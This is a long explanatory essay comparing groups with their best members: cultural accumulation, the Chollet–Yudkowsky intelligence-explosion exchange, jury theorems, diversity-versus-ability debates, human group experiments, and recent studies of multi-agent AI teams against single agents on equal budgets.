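The famous examples also don't show how common simultaneous invention is, because people remember the coincidences. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that nobody has analysed a random sample of innovations. *Not by transmission alone* adds that things reinvented often may be easier to invent. The wheel, by contrast, seems to have been invented only once. An idea that very few people would ever think of depends even more on others to preserve and spread it, but its particular inventor may also have mattered a great deal.

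### Ridley on exchange

Copying makes people more alike, but much of what a society knows depends on its members knowing different things. The science writer Matt Ridley (2011) centres his account on this point in *Collective intelligence*, where he calls human achievement "entirely a networking phenomenon". He argues that people each get good at one thing and exchange the results, which allows them to do things they don't understand. He cites the economist Leonard Read, who wrote that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The knowledge is spread among thousands of graphite miners, lumberjacks, designers and factory workers.

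Ridley's evidence includes the trading cities of Greece, Italy and Holland, and the Neanderthals, who had big brains but never built a civilisation. He also accepts that a big brain and language were necessary for civilisation, which conflicts with his word "entirely", because a success that required several things can't be due to only one of them. This objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim that differences between human societies depend much more on exchange than on how clever their members are.

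Specialisation also has a drawback, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe with a model. In it, each person can learn 12 units of knowledge and a village needs four trades. A person who specialises learns 12 units of one trade, while a person who learns all four equally learns only 3 units of each. Specialists know more about their own trade, but two people from different trades share no knowledge, so they find it harder to work together. In a larger population, people can specialise further without making coordination harder. A small town needs a doctor who treats everything, while New York can support one who treats only a small part of the kidney.

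### Chollet's argument from civilisation

Chollet's 2017 essay uses the same general view to argue against an intelligence explosion in AI. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he says that human problem-solving ability lies mainly in external, collective tools rather than in biological brains, which he calls "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". He argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have achieved what a gifted person can today, because they would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

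On this view, civilisation as a whole will build a superhuman AI, using billions of brains and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Chollet concludes that the AI, like an individual person, will not be able to build something greater than itself. He expects it to contribute to civilisation, which will use it to make further progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that this conclusion follows only if no single agent could ever get much further with a problem than civilisation had after great effort. He considers that premise obviously false, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the best human chess player even though people had studied the game for centuries. Anyone who thinks designing AI is different from chess, he argues, has to explain why.

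Yudkowsky also argues that dependence on an environment doesn't limit intelligence in the way Chollet's argument requires. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, their surroundings and other chimpanzees, but this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than them. Someone looking only at the smartest chimpanzees would have had no reason to expect a Moon landing. He suggests that an AI that needs civilisation's knowledge could read the internet.

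### What the reply refutes

Deep Blue is a counterexample that refutes the general premise. It doesn't show that a machine can do without civilisation, because IBM's engineers built it using other people's mathematics, electronics and knowledge of chess. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it learned Go without human games, though people still supplied its learning method and computers. In both cases, a collective built a system that surpassed the collective's best players.

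Chollet's historical claim therefore holds, since no individual could have produced Deep Blue from nothing. But it doesn't follow that a system made by a civilisation must remain weaker than the civilisation at every task. Building better AI may still differ from playing chess, because it requires slow experiments and has no fixed rules, but Chollet would have to argue for that separately.

The chimpanzee example has a similar limit. It shows that a different brain can make an enormous difference, which Ridley's account also requires. But an astronaut also has thousands of years of culture to draw on, and a human without culture would not have reached the Moon either. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that human brains grew larger mainly because larger brains were useful for learning from others. If they are right, much of what makes the human brain special is its ability to use what other people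 know.

### Solving a problem now or accumulating solutions

Both sides can accept nearly all these facts because they mean different things by "intelligence". Yudkowsky is mostly interested in the power to solve a problem now. Henrich and Muthukrishna are explaining a process that accumulates solutions over generations. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a similar distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They call an individual's cognitive capacity "intelligence" and the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology, "techne".

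In Henrich's account of Tasmania, the islanders' techne declined without any decline in their individual intelligence. A hunter from the later period should have done as well on an unfamiliar puzzle as one from the earlier period. The cassava cooks likewise knew how to deal with the poison, though none of them could have worked out the method on demand. Under the best-member standard, a society with accumulated knowledge easily beats any member who has to start from nothing, but its advantage is less clear over a member who has already learned what the society knows about a problem and must now solve a new one.

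The distinction becomes less clear when people inherit a way of learning. Chollet's 2019 formula gives a learner no credit for inherited knowledge of a task. But Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that some inherited skills, such as study techniques or the mathematics that helps with programming, make other learning easier. A student who has them may need far less practice with a new subject. Part of the student's current ability to solve problems then comes from the process that accumulated those skills.

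Knowledge can also accumulate without many minds. AlphaGo Zero built up its knowledge of Go within a single program because it could play millions of games and the rules reliably determined who won each one, whereas the cassava cooks had to eat their food for years to find out whether it was safe. A single person could have tested very few recipes in a lifetime.

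## When human groups beat their best member

A society can build up knowledge over centuries even if its committees are no better than their best members. But a group that has to answer a question today can only use what its members already know. Whether it beats its best member depends mainly on how it combines their answers, whether they make the same mistakes, and whether they can recognise the right answer when one of them has it.

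### Eleven voters and an expert

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for large groups in 1785. He assumed that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about a yes-or-no question, and that voters make their mistakes independently. It follows that a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer than a smaller one, and that a huge group is almost certain to. *Jury theorems* calls these two conclusions growing reliability and infallibility.

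If n voters are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Adding up the results for every k above half of n gives the chance of a correct majority. For eleven voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the total is 92.2 percent. The majority fails only when at least six of them are wrong, and on average only 3.3 are.

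These eleven easily beat their best member because they are all equally good. If an expert who is right 95 percent of the time replaces one of them, the group is right about 94.8 percent of the time, so the expert would do at least as well alone. When the expert is right, the group needs at least five of the other ten to vote correctly, which happens 95.3 percent of the time. When the expert is wrong, it needs at least six, which happens 85.0 percent of the time.

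| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One ordinary voter | 70.0% |
| Eleven ordinary voters | 92.2% |
| The expert alone | 95.0% |
| Ten ordinary voters and the expert, one vote each | 94.8% |
| The same group, with three votes for the expert | 97.2% |

The last row shows that the ten ordinary voters know something useful. With three votes, the expert usually decides the outcome, but seven of the others can still overrule a mistake. The group then beats its best member, provided it knows who that is. If it mistakenly gives the three votes to an ordinary voter, its accuracy falls to 91.1 percent, lower than when everyone has one vote.

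According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, results like Condorcet's are the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make good decisions. These results depend on voters being right more often than not. If eleven voters are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 24.7 percent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that percentage further.

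### Mistakes that voters share

People who read the same newspaper or went to the same school don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose that with probability c, all members give the same answer, which is right 70 percent of the time. Otherwise they err independently, as Condorcet assumed. An unlimited group is then always right in the independent cases but no better than one person in the rest, so its accuracy is

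0.7c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.3c

If c is 0.6, eleven voters are right 78.9 percent of the time, and no number of voters can do better than 82 percent. Once c is above one-sixth, even an unlimited group does worse than the expert who is right 95 percent of the time. The same limit would apply to AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, showing all the jurors the same good evidence makes each of them more likely to be right, but if that evidence is misleading, it misleads them all at once.

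Large groups can also do badly when some questions fool most people. A 2018 paper by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), considers committees that face mostly easy questions and a few surprisingly difficult ones. For example, a committee might face questions that are 70 percent easy and 30 percent misleading, with each member answering the easy ones correctly 90 percent of the time and the misleading ones 40 percent of the time.

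| Members | Easy questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 24.7% | 77.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Five members are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right. Adding more mostly makes the committee more likely to get the misleading questions wrong, and a very large committee does worse than one person.

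*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from two models in which people have several clues, some of them shared. Accuracy kept rising with group size in only a minority of the environments. A large group that relies on a shared clue will follow it almost every time, even when it is wrong. In a small group, chance differences between members sometimes lead the group to follow the other clues instead.

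### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a number, a group can take the average of its members' guesses. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised an equation for this case called the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's error = average individual error − diversity

The crowd's error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. The average individual error is the average squared distance between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the average guess.

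Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 104 and 112. Their average is 102, so the crowd's squared error is 2² = 4. The individual squared errors are 100, 16 and 144, which average 86.7. The guesses are 12, 2 and 10 away from 102, so the diversity is (144 + 4 + 100) ÷ 3, or 82.7. The equation holds here because 86.7 − 82.7 = 4.

The average squared error of individual guesses always equals the squared error of the average guess plus the average squared distance of the guesses from that average. Each person's error is their distance from the average guess plus the average guess's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squared distances and a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the group because the distances above the average balance those below it.

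Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's error is never larger than the average individual error. In this example the crowd also beats its best member, whose guess of 104 has an error of 16, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. If the guesses are 90, 100 and 116, the average is again 102 and the crowd's error is again 4. The average individual error is 118.7 and the diversity is 114.7, both higher than before. Yet the second person was exactly right, so the crowd did worse than its best member.

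A crowd can beat its best member only if some guesses are too high and others too low. If everyone guesses too high, the lowest guess is always at least as good as the average. Having guesses on both sides of the truth is still not enough, as the example of the person who guessed 100 shows. Diversity doesn't help by itself either. If a fourth person joins the first group and guesses 200, diversity rises from 82.7 to 1,862.8, but the crowd's error also rises, from 4 to 702.3.

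In Gordon's 1924 experiment, one of those AI Impacts lists, the average of a group's estimates of an object's weight was more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. The theorem guarantees the first result for any group if the comparison is with the average individual error. The improvement with group size is more informative because it suggests that people's errors were different enough to cancel.

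### Whether diversity trumps ability

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team picked at random from a varied pool of problem solvers beat a team of the pool's best performers, a result they summed up as "diversity trumps ability." They argued that the best performers in a large pool are similar to one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

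The problem solvers were simple computer procedures that searched a circle of 2,000 positions, each with a random value, for the highest value. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 20, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 of them. The solver [3, 8, 15] checks the position three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with eight places, then 15, then three again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. *The Logic of Diversity* describes teams in which the solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. A team of ten random solvers found higher values than a team of the ten best.

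Hong and Page also presented a theorem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), considers it little more than a restatement of its assumptions. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. It follows immediately that all the solvers together always succeed, while copies of the best solver, however many there are, sometimes fail.

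Thompson illustrates the theorem with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six and so find the answer. Choosing the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws instead gives 50 copies of the single best solver, since it will come up far more than 50 times. The random team does better because it contains the best solver and the other five.

Page had applied the theorem to hiring. He advised an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants to look for differences among them rather than simply rank them by ability. Thompson objects that the theorem doesn't apply to this case, because the employer would need many clones of every applicant. She also found an error. If two places have equal values, solvers can move back and forth between them without making progress, so the theorem needs the assumption that all values differ.

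Her criticism of the simulation is less convincing. She reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. As evidence, she built teams with the highest possible diversity scores, and they did worse than a typical random team. But she used Hong and Page's measure, which compares two lists position by position. By that measure, [10, 6, 17] and [17, 10, 6] are completely different, although they contain the same three step sizes. A team could get the maximum score while using only ten of the 20 step sizes.

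The solvers Thompson prints from one of her runs support Hong and Page's explanation. Three of the ten best solvers use the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and the ten together use only ten step sizes, while her sample random team uses 19. A team gets stuck only where none of its members' steps leads higher, so the random team is much less likely to get stuck. Different steps do help here, even though the original measure of diversity captures those differences badly.

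The simulation's definition of ability is a bigger problem. Because the values are random, a solver that does well on one circle may have steps that happen to suit that circle. In most real work, someone who is good at one problem has learned something that helps with the next. The setup also excludes the best possible solver, which would check all 2,000 numbers and always find the highest.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. Romaniega (2023) criticises the political theorist Hélène Landemore for using the theorem to defend democracy. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

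Earlier research on people, reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, suggests that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. This may be because errors can cancel out when estimates are combined, but combining several wrong proofs doesn't produce a correct one.

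### The sum, the best or the worst member

The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how a group combines its members' work. The table follows the summary in the University of Oregon's *Task performance*, with some examples added.

| Type of task | Example | What the group can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | pulling in a tug of war | the sum of its members' efforts, which exceeds the best |
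| Compensatory | averaging guesses of a weight | better than most members |
| Disjunctive | giving one answer to a maths problem | as good as the best member |
| Conjunctive | climbing a mountain roped together | limited by the worst member |

These are upper limits, and groups often fall short of them because of what Steiner called process losses. For example, people in a tug of war may pull at different moments, and a member with the right answer to a maths problem may fail to persuade the others.

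In Steiner's terms, the Go-playing company in Arbital's argument has a disjunctive task, while the task of Boeing's engineers is closer to additive. But aircraft design is also partly conjunctive, since one badly designed part can ground the aircraft. Adding an engineer then helps only if that person's part is good enough.

The limit on disjunctive tasks applies to each question separately. If Ruth, Tom and Ines always followed whoever was right, their group would do only as well on each quiz question as the member who did best on it, but its total would be higher than Ruth's. So a group can beat its best member over a whole test using only ideas its members already had.

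### Four people and one puzzle

Early experiments often compared groups with the average individual, which is an easy standard on disjunctive tasks. In 1932, Shaw gave puzzles to students working alone or in groups of four. One puzzle was to get missionaries and cannibals across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. AI Impacts reports that the groups did substantially better, mostly because they were much more likely to find a solution at all.

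Later researchers pointed out that this could happen without any cooperation. If each person has a 14 percent chance of solving a puzzle alone, the chance that at least one of four people solves it is

1 − 0.86⁴ = 0.45

A group of four could therefore succeed 45 percent of the time just by recognising a correct solution when any member finds one. Discussion adds something only if the group does better than that.

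This standard is harder to meet than the best-member standard. If each of four people has a 14 percent chance of solving a problem, so does the best member, and a group that succeeds 30 percent of the time easily beats that member. The group still does worse than four people who work separately and count as successful if any one of them solves it. Comparing the group with four separate people is the closest human equivalent of giving a group of AI agents and a single agent the same budget, because both sides use four people.

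Shaw did see signs that members helped one another. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the member who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. A member can catch an error this way without being unusually able, as long as they haven't made the same mistake.

Other early experiments had mixed results. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A solved crossword is easy to check because the words have to fit together, but making one is harder to share, since every word a person adds restricts what the others can do. In 1952, Taylor and Faust had people play a game like "twenty questions." Groups of two or four did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

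### Groups that beat the best of several people

Laughlin and colleagues used the harder comparison in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in a secret order, and people tried to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters, then guessed part of the code and learned whether they were right.

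Clever questions reduce the number of trials needed. Someone who asks for A + B and gets the two-letter answer CF knows that C is 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Asking for the sum of all ten letters reveals two digits at once, because the total is always 45 and the answer gives the letters for 4 and 5.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they asked more complex questions. Pairs needed more trials than groups of three, but adding a fourth or fifth person made no noticeable difference. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same advantage for groups of three on similar number puzzles.

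These results contradict the claim that a group can think no better than its best member on a single problem. The groups were compared with the best of several individuals, so luck in having an able member can't explain the results. However, the task suits groups unusually well, because once somebody suggests adding all ten letters, the others can see at once why it works, and every guess gets a reliable answer.

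Groups do less well when good ideas are harder to recognise. In an experiment reported in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people had to discover a general rule from examples. Groups of four were only as good as the second-best of four individuals at finding the right rule, but matched the best at rejecting rules that the evidence contradicted. Rejecting a rule is easier because it takes only one contrary example, while a wrong rule may fit any number of examples. *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups may do worse than smaller ones on problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

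### A general factor for groups

Groups might also differ in general ability, as people do. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance in the first study (40 groups) and 44 percent in the second (152 groups).

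The 43 percent should be compared with 20 percent, the least the largest factor could account for if the five tests were completely unrelated. Using a stricter method, Woolley and colleagues put the figures for the two studies at 31 and 35 percent. But the factor also predicted how well groups would do on a new task. In the first study, its correlation with their later results at checkers against a computer was 0.52.

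The factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, and this finding attracted the most attention. Across both studies, the factor had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It was more strongly related to how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

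This doesn't mean that the groups were smarter than their best members. A group factor shows that some groups are consistently better than others, but not how groups compare with their members, just as a general factor in AI models doesn't show how the models compare with people. Woolley and colleagues also had 63 people do the second study's architectural design task alone. They used the results to show that intelligence predicted individual scores better than group scores, but didn't report whether the groups' designs were better than the individuals'.

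In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) challenged the finding with three studies of their own. A forum summary of the paper reports that the studies included 312 people in total and that individual IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences in group performance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, where Woolley and colleagues had found less than 0.2.

Small samples may explain part of this gap. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the correlation with the most intelligent member's score was 0.27, but with only 40 groups the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to above 0.5. The choice of tasks may explain more of it. In the same study, the most intelligent member's score correlated at 0.33 with the group's results on visual puzzles, which are much like an IQ test, and at −0.04 with its results on planning a shopping trip. A set of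 tasks with more puzzles would make individual intelligence look more important.

Later reviews have not settled the matter. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between the group factor and performance on other group tasks, compared with 0.06 for the members' average IQ. The IQ figure came from only five samples, and three earlier reviews had put that correlation at 0.28. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

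The same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that the analysis covered only studies by the same team and left out others, most of which had conflicting results. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one, but 29 groups are few for choosing between such models.

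The original team has since changed its account too. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) uses the same 22 studies to divide the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. This model worked especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. Such experience can also affect a group's performance. In a 2015 lie-detection experiment described by AI Impacts, groups that had worked together before did better than newly formed ones. Earlier research had found that new groups were no better at detecting lies than individuals.

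## How groups of AI agents perform against a single agent

Experiments on human groups have to compare different people, because someone who has tried a puzzle alone will remember it when they try it again in a team. Researchers can run the same AI model alone, in a team or ten times in a row, because it keeps no memory of earlier attempts. This should make it easy to tell whether a team adds anything, but many comparisons have let the team do far more work than the single agent.

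### Four ways to arrange agents

Suppose a shop owner asks several AI agents why sales fell in March. In voting over samples, each agent investigates the whole question alone, and the owner takes the most common answer. In a debate, the agents also read one another's answers and revise their own. A lead agent with helpers splits the question among them, with one looking at prices, another at deliveries and a third at competitors, and then combines their findings. In an open community, the owner posts the question where many agents can see it and waits for replies.

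| Arrangement | What passes between agents | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over samples | nothing | the most common answer |
| Debate | answers and reasons, over several rounds | agreement or a final vote |
| Lead agent with helpers | instructions one way, findings the other | the lead agent |
| Open community | public posts and comments | nothing, unless the members agree |

Agents don't need to communicate to vote, so a vote among ten copies of a model is the same as a vote among ten answers from one copy. Researchers can therefore use voting to give a single agent as much computation as a whole team.

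In the other arrangements, agents send messages that are shorter than the work they describe. A single agent can look back at what it has read and tried, but a lead agent sees only what its helpers report. If the helper who checked competitors leaves out a one-week sale across the street, the lead agent cannot take it into account. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a "coordination tax". But helpers can work at the same time and cover more material.

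### What counts as a gain

A team of agents can outscore a single agent partly because it makes more attempts. Suppose a team of ten agents answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly and one agent answers 45 percent, but the team does about ten times the work. If the single agent answers each question ten times and submits its most common answer, it scores 58 percent. Voting helps it on questions where the right answer comes up less than half the time but more often than any one wrong answer. Of the team's 15-point lead, 13 points therefore came from making more attempts and 2 from collaboration. On a test of 100 questions, a 2-point difference could easily be luck.

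Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring the gain from collaboration as

Γ = team's score ÷ best score of one agent with the same budget

In this example Γ is 60 ÷ 58, or 1.03. Comparing the team with a single attempt would have given 1.33. Fan and colleagues count a gain as real only if Γ is reliably above 1, and they require the single agent to use its budget as well as it can. That condition matters because one very long attempt may achieve less than ten short ones.

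The ratio Γ can mislead when scores are very high or very low. If a single agent scores 95 percent, a perfect team has a Γ of only 1.05, even though it has eliminated every error. If the agent scores 1 percent and the team scores 2 percent, Γ is 2. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the ratio. "Budget" also needs a definition, because teams that use the same number of tokens can differ in price if they use different models.

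Some studies compare a group with a baseline other than a single agent, which answers a different question. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure the value of communication by comparing a team with the same agents when they cannot communicate. This shows whether communication helps the team, but not whether one agent could have done the job alone. The paper uses Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden minority. Mathematicians have worked out how often the majority wins if everyone votes blindly, so groups of 8 to 100 agents can be compared with the same known standard.

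Token budgets can differ greatly. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that handing work to agents multiplied token use by 15.

### Financial research and Minecraft

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six tests. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind of team the agents debated, and in another they had a lead agent. Hybrid teams had a lead agent and helpers that could also message one another. In the fourth kind, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

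The table shows the best team result the researchers report for each test, averaged over the models. The values of Γ follow from the scores.

| Test | One agent | Best team | Arrangement | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | lead agent | 1.81 |
| Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | debate | 1.09 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | debate | 1.06 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | separate work | 1.02 |
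| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | hybrid | 0.98 |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | hybrid | 0.61 |

Choosing the best of several teams after seeing the results favours the teams. Averaged over all arrangements and tests, using a team changed performance by only −0.3 percent. The results for command-line and software tasks are also imprecise, because each model attempted only 20 tasks in each arrangement.

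The financial questions were easy to divide into separate tasks. In one example about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, but its research was too narrow. In the team, one helper studied regulation and news, another studied the filings, and a third studied the effects on the companies' operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

In Minecraft, a video game about building things, each step depended on the one before, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Agents working separately succeeded only 17.0 percent of the time. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and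 the agents' messages used tokens they could have used for reasoning.

A lead agent also helped by checking its helpers' work. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for teams with a lead agent. But the more elaborate organisation of hybrid teams led to misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what in 12.4 percent of cases.

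Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Yet they report that a single agent achieved 67.7 successes for a given number of tokens, while a team with a lead agent achieved 21.5. The two had almost the same overall success rate, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Messages between agents may not have counted towards the budget. If they didn't, the results understate the teams' losses, and some of the teams' gain in finance may have come from extra computation. The single agent also used its budget for more rounds of reasoning rather than several separate attempts, which may not have been the best use of it.

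### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to predict when a team would help. The part about adding agents is

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single agent's score

Here the score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The effect of adding agents reaches zero at a score of 0.17, or a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that level, extra agents tend to make results worse, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead.

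This rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test that the researchers checked in command-line tasks and software repair. It fits other results only roughly. Debate improved results on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, and a lead agent worsened them on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time. The −0.236 was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for results within each test being similar. The general idea is plausible, but six tests are too few to establish a threshold of 45 percent.

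### Debate on an equal budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026) kept the amount of thinking fixed and got a less favourable result for teams. Its questions required combining several facts, such as how old the director of *Jaws* was when the film came out. An agent has to identify Steven Spielberg before it can look up his date of birth, so a helper assigned to find the date would have to wait.

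The researchers compared one agent with five kinds of team, including one whose members debate and one that combines separate answers (an ensemble). They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families. With the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless it had too much trouble using the information in its context. A team may then help because each member has less to keep track of.

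The researchers conclude that extra computation and differences in the use of context explain many of the gains others have reported for teams. Their result applies to questions with linked steps, so it does not contradict the gain in financial research, where helpers could start at once.

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Smit and colleagues, which found in 2024 that debate between agents did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer. Discussion can also change a group's majority answer from right to wrong. This happens if two of three agents start with the right answer and the third persuades one of them to adopt its wrong answer.

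### Groups of four to 128 agents

Teams can also become too large. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this at NTT Research and Harvard in *Flag Game*. A computer picked one of 28 national flags and showed each agent a sixteenth of it. The agents then talked in pairs, and each time one told the other its guess and a one-sentence reason. All the agents in this part of the study were copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

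The agents' average accuracy was highest in groups of 16. The table shows how the games ended. The ranges reflect different definitions of a split and of consensus, from 75 to 100 percent agreement. The remaining games ended in neither.

| Agents | Agreed on the right flag | Agreed on a wrong flag | Split between rival answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
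| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Groups of four and groups of 16 agreed on the right flag equally often, but groups of 16 were much less likely to agree on a wrong one. Larger groups tended to split instead. Each size played only about 40 games, so a fall from 50 to 40 percent is a difference of about four games. The exact group size at which performance peaks is therefore uncertain, but the change from wrong agreement to splits is much clearer.

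Agents can split over the flags of France and Peru because both contain red and white, so an agent that sees only those colours cannot tell them apart. In one series of games, a group of four agents lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed correctly on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

A simple calculation shows why a middling size can be best. Suppose 20 percent of the pieces identify the right country, 3 percent seem to identify a rival and the rest could be either. The chance that a group of n agents has evidence for the right country and none for the rival is

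0.97ⁿ − 0.77ⁿ

The figure is 53 percent for four agents, 66 percent for eight, 60 percent for 16 and 14 percent for 64. A small group may have no good evidence, while a large one almost certainly includes some agents that have misleading evidence and keep repeating it. In Pavlova and Tanaka's model, this difference alone does not make average accuracy peak. The result also depends on which answer undecided agents tend to favour.

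Accuracy also depended on how much the agents were told to trust one another. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, average accuracy was 54 percent if they were told to rely mostly on their own evidence and 81 percent if they were told to treat the other guesses as strong evidence. When agents talked in pairs, the strongest instruction to trust others did worse than a milder one, because agents relied too much on partners who were wrong.

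The experiment does not show whether a team beats one agent, because nobody gave all the pieces to a single agent. The closest test used a manager that saw none of the flag but read reports from eight observers. The manager answered correctly in up to 57 percent of games when it was GPT-5.4, compared with about 48 percent when it was GPT-4o. The best group size, 16, is unlikely to carry over to other work. Shaw explains in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's account for business readers, that this number is specific to the task, model and way of communicating.

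*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But total use kept rising as teams grew. For example, eight agents using 50,000 tokens each would use four times as many in total as one agent using 100,000. Tokens per agent also do not measure the quality of the application.

### Two million agents that rarely reply

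MoltBook is a social media site for AI agents. Its more than two million members browse, post and comment without assigned roles. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a community could solve problems that its best members could not. The researchers posted tasks through their own agents, which looked like ordinary members.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Only 35 of the posts received comments. For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they describe as the two most capable and frequently used models behind the site's agents.

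| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 with comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| At least one comment was right | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| The discussion as a whole was right | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The first column mostly measures how often nobody commented. The second is a better test of discussion, but its percentages represent five, seven, four and three questions, so the differences are small. Still, the discussions showed no sign of producing answers that individual commenters had missed. The researchers used an AI model to rate the comments, and it classified 76.5 percent of them as superficial or irrelevant.

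Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models then did better on the 35 questions, one did the same and five did worse.

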